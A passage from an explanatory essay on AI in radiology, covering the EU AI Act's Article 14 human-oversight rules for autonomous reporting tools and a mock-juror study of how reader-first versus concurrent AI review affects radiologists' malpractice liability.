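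MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, had argued for putting the AI requirements into the existing device rules so that companies would not have parallel obligations under two laws. Lawmakers gave industrial AI an exemption but kept medical devices under the high-risk requirements.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a new provision that lets the European Commission limit several of the AI Act's requirements, including those on human oversight, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make the medical device rules the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The oversight rules that take effect for radiology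 in 2028 may therefore differ from the current text.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output in a particular case, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name.

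Article 14 names a psychological bias, which is unusual for a law and welcome, but awareness is a modest goal. A company might try to meet it with a paragraph in the manual and a training slide. In experiments by Vicente and Matute, a warning reduced the errors that people picked up from a biased tool but did not eliminate them. A company could instead have the software withhold its result until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. Article 14 would allow either approach and sets no minimum catch rate for either.

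### Whether software that reports alone can comply

Article 14 requires a system to be open to effective human oversight, but it does not require a person to review every output. Autonomous reporting therefore does not necessarily breach it, even though nobody reads the scans that the tool classifies as normal. The Article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. With limited exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The lawmakers evidently could have required a human check of each case for medical devices too, but they did not.

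A hospital could therefore argue that it complies if radiologists monitor the tool's results, check a sample of its "normal" reports, can read any scan on request and can switch the tool off. Vara makes a similar case for its monitoring system.

The difficult part of Article 14 is the power to reverse the output in a particular case. In the earlier example, the software called a 58-year-old woman's small cancer normal. A radiologist at the clinic has the authority and the means to overrule that result, but no reason to do so, because no one has looked at her images. The clinic complies if Article 14 requires only that a person *could* step in. But if effective oversight requires that someone have a realistic chance of knowing when to step in, monitoring and a stop button are probably not enough.

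The more lenient reading seems to fit the text better, given the special rule for biometrics. Even so, a clinic can make the power much easier to use. It can send women with symptoms or a previous cancer straight to a radiologist, tell patients and their doctors when no person has read the scan, and make it easy to ask for a person to read it. These measures help only when someone has a reason to doubt the result, and a woman without symptoms usually has none.

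The clause on automation bias matters most for tools that advise a radiologist. It has little relevance to a tool that works without a reader, because there is no one whose judgment it could bias. A company that removed the reader would remove automation bias but also the chance of catching the error, so complying with the clause is very weak evidence that the arrangement is safe.

### How jurors judge the radiologist

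Courts get involved after a patient has been harmed. In the United States, a patient who sues a radiologist for a missed diagnosis must show that the radiologist fell short of the ordinary standard of care, and a jury may decide whether that happened. Most of these cases settle out of court or take years, so researchers have begun testing how people react to hypothetical ones.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a study in which 282 adults read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors ordered a CT scan to rule out a brain bleed before giving a clot-dissolving drug, which can make a bleed much worse. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage as a result.

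The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI result visible. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then with the AI result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Participants then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

| How the radiologist read the scan | Participants | Sided with the patient |
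|---|---|---|
| Once, with AI | 142 | 106 (74.7%) |
| First without AI, then with it | 140 | 74 (52.9%) |

The gap of about 22 percentage points is too large to explain by chance (p = 0.0002), but it is less clear what the participants were rewarding. The second radiologist formed an independent opinion, and also read the scan twice and presumably spent longer on the case. A version in which the radiologist read the scan twice, both times with the AI result in view, would have helped to separate the effect of independence from the effect of effort.

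AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that nearly the same share of participants sided with the patient after two readings as in scenarios where the radiologist had no AI. If that comparison holds, the second reading only removed the extra blame for overruling an AI that turned out to be right. The participants answered alone and online, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or debating the case with other jurors, so the percentages are a poor forecast of real verdicts.

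The experiment measured blame and showed that it can change while safety stays the same. Both versions had the same missed bleed, drug and brain damage. Participants were considerably more forgiving when there was an additional reading, even though it didn't help the patient.

A hospital's lawyers might still recommend that radiologists read each scan before seeing the AI result, and that could be good for patients. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the researchers expect two readings to reduce automation bias, but they offer this as theory. Direct tests of reader-first review have had mixed results. The benefit depends largely on how seriously radiologists take the first reading. One who is behind schedule could glance at the scan, click "normal" and open the AI result seconds later. The record would show two readings, which might impress a jury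 even though the first did little for the patient.

Fear of blame can also make radiologists more likely to agree with the software. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, one of the researchers: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that this caution leads to anxiety and further tests for patients.

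In the example of 10,000 scans, the concurrent reader wrongly rejected 2.7 of the software's correct flags and sent 198 healthy patients for tests. A reader who accepted every flag would avoid those 2.7 misses and could never be accused of ignoring a correct flag, but would send 990 healthy patients for tests. That is about 290 more healthy patients tested for each miss avoided.

When the software misses something, the incentive is more dangerous, because the safer choice for the radiologist may be worse for the patient. In earlier work with the same case, the team found that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable who had agreed with the AI than one who had disagreed with it. If the radiologist reports the 65-year-old man's mass against the software's "normal" and it proves harmless, the man has had a needless CT scan and the radiologist has overruled software that was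 right. If the radiologist follows the software and the cancer spreads, a jury may well be more lenient because the software made the same mistake.

The 2026 experiment did not test a case in which the AI missed the disease, so it is unknown whether reading first would protect a radiologist there. It could instead hurt the radiologist's defense. Suppose that, under reader-first review, a radiologist records a mass, then withdraws the finding after the software reports "normal." The patient's lawyer could show the jury the correct first opinion, whereas concurrent reading would have left no record that the radiologist saw the mass.
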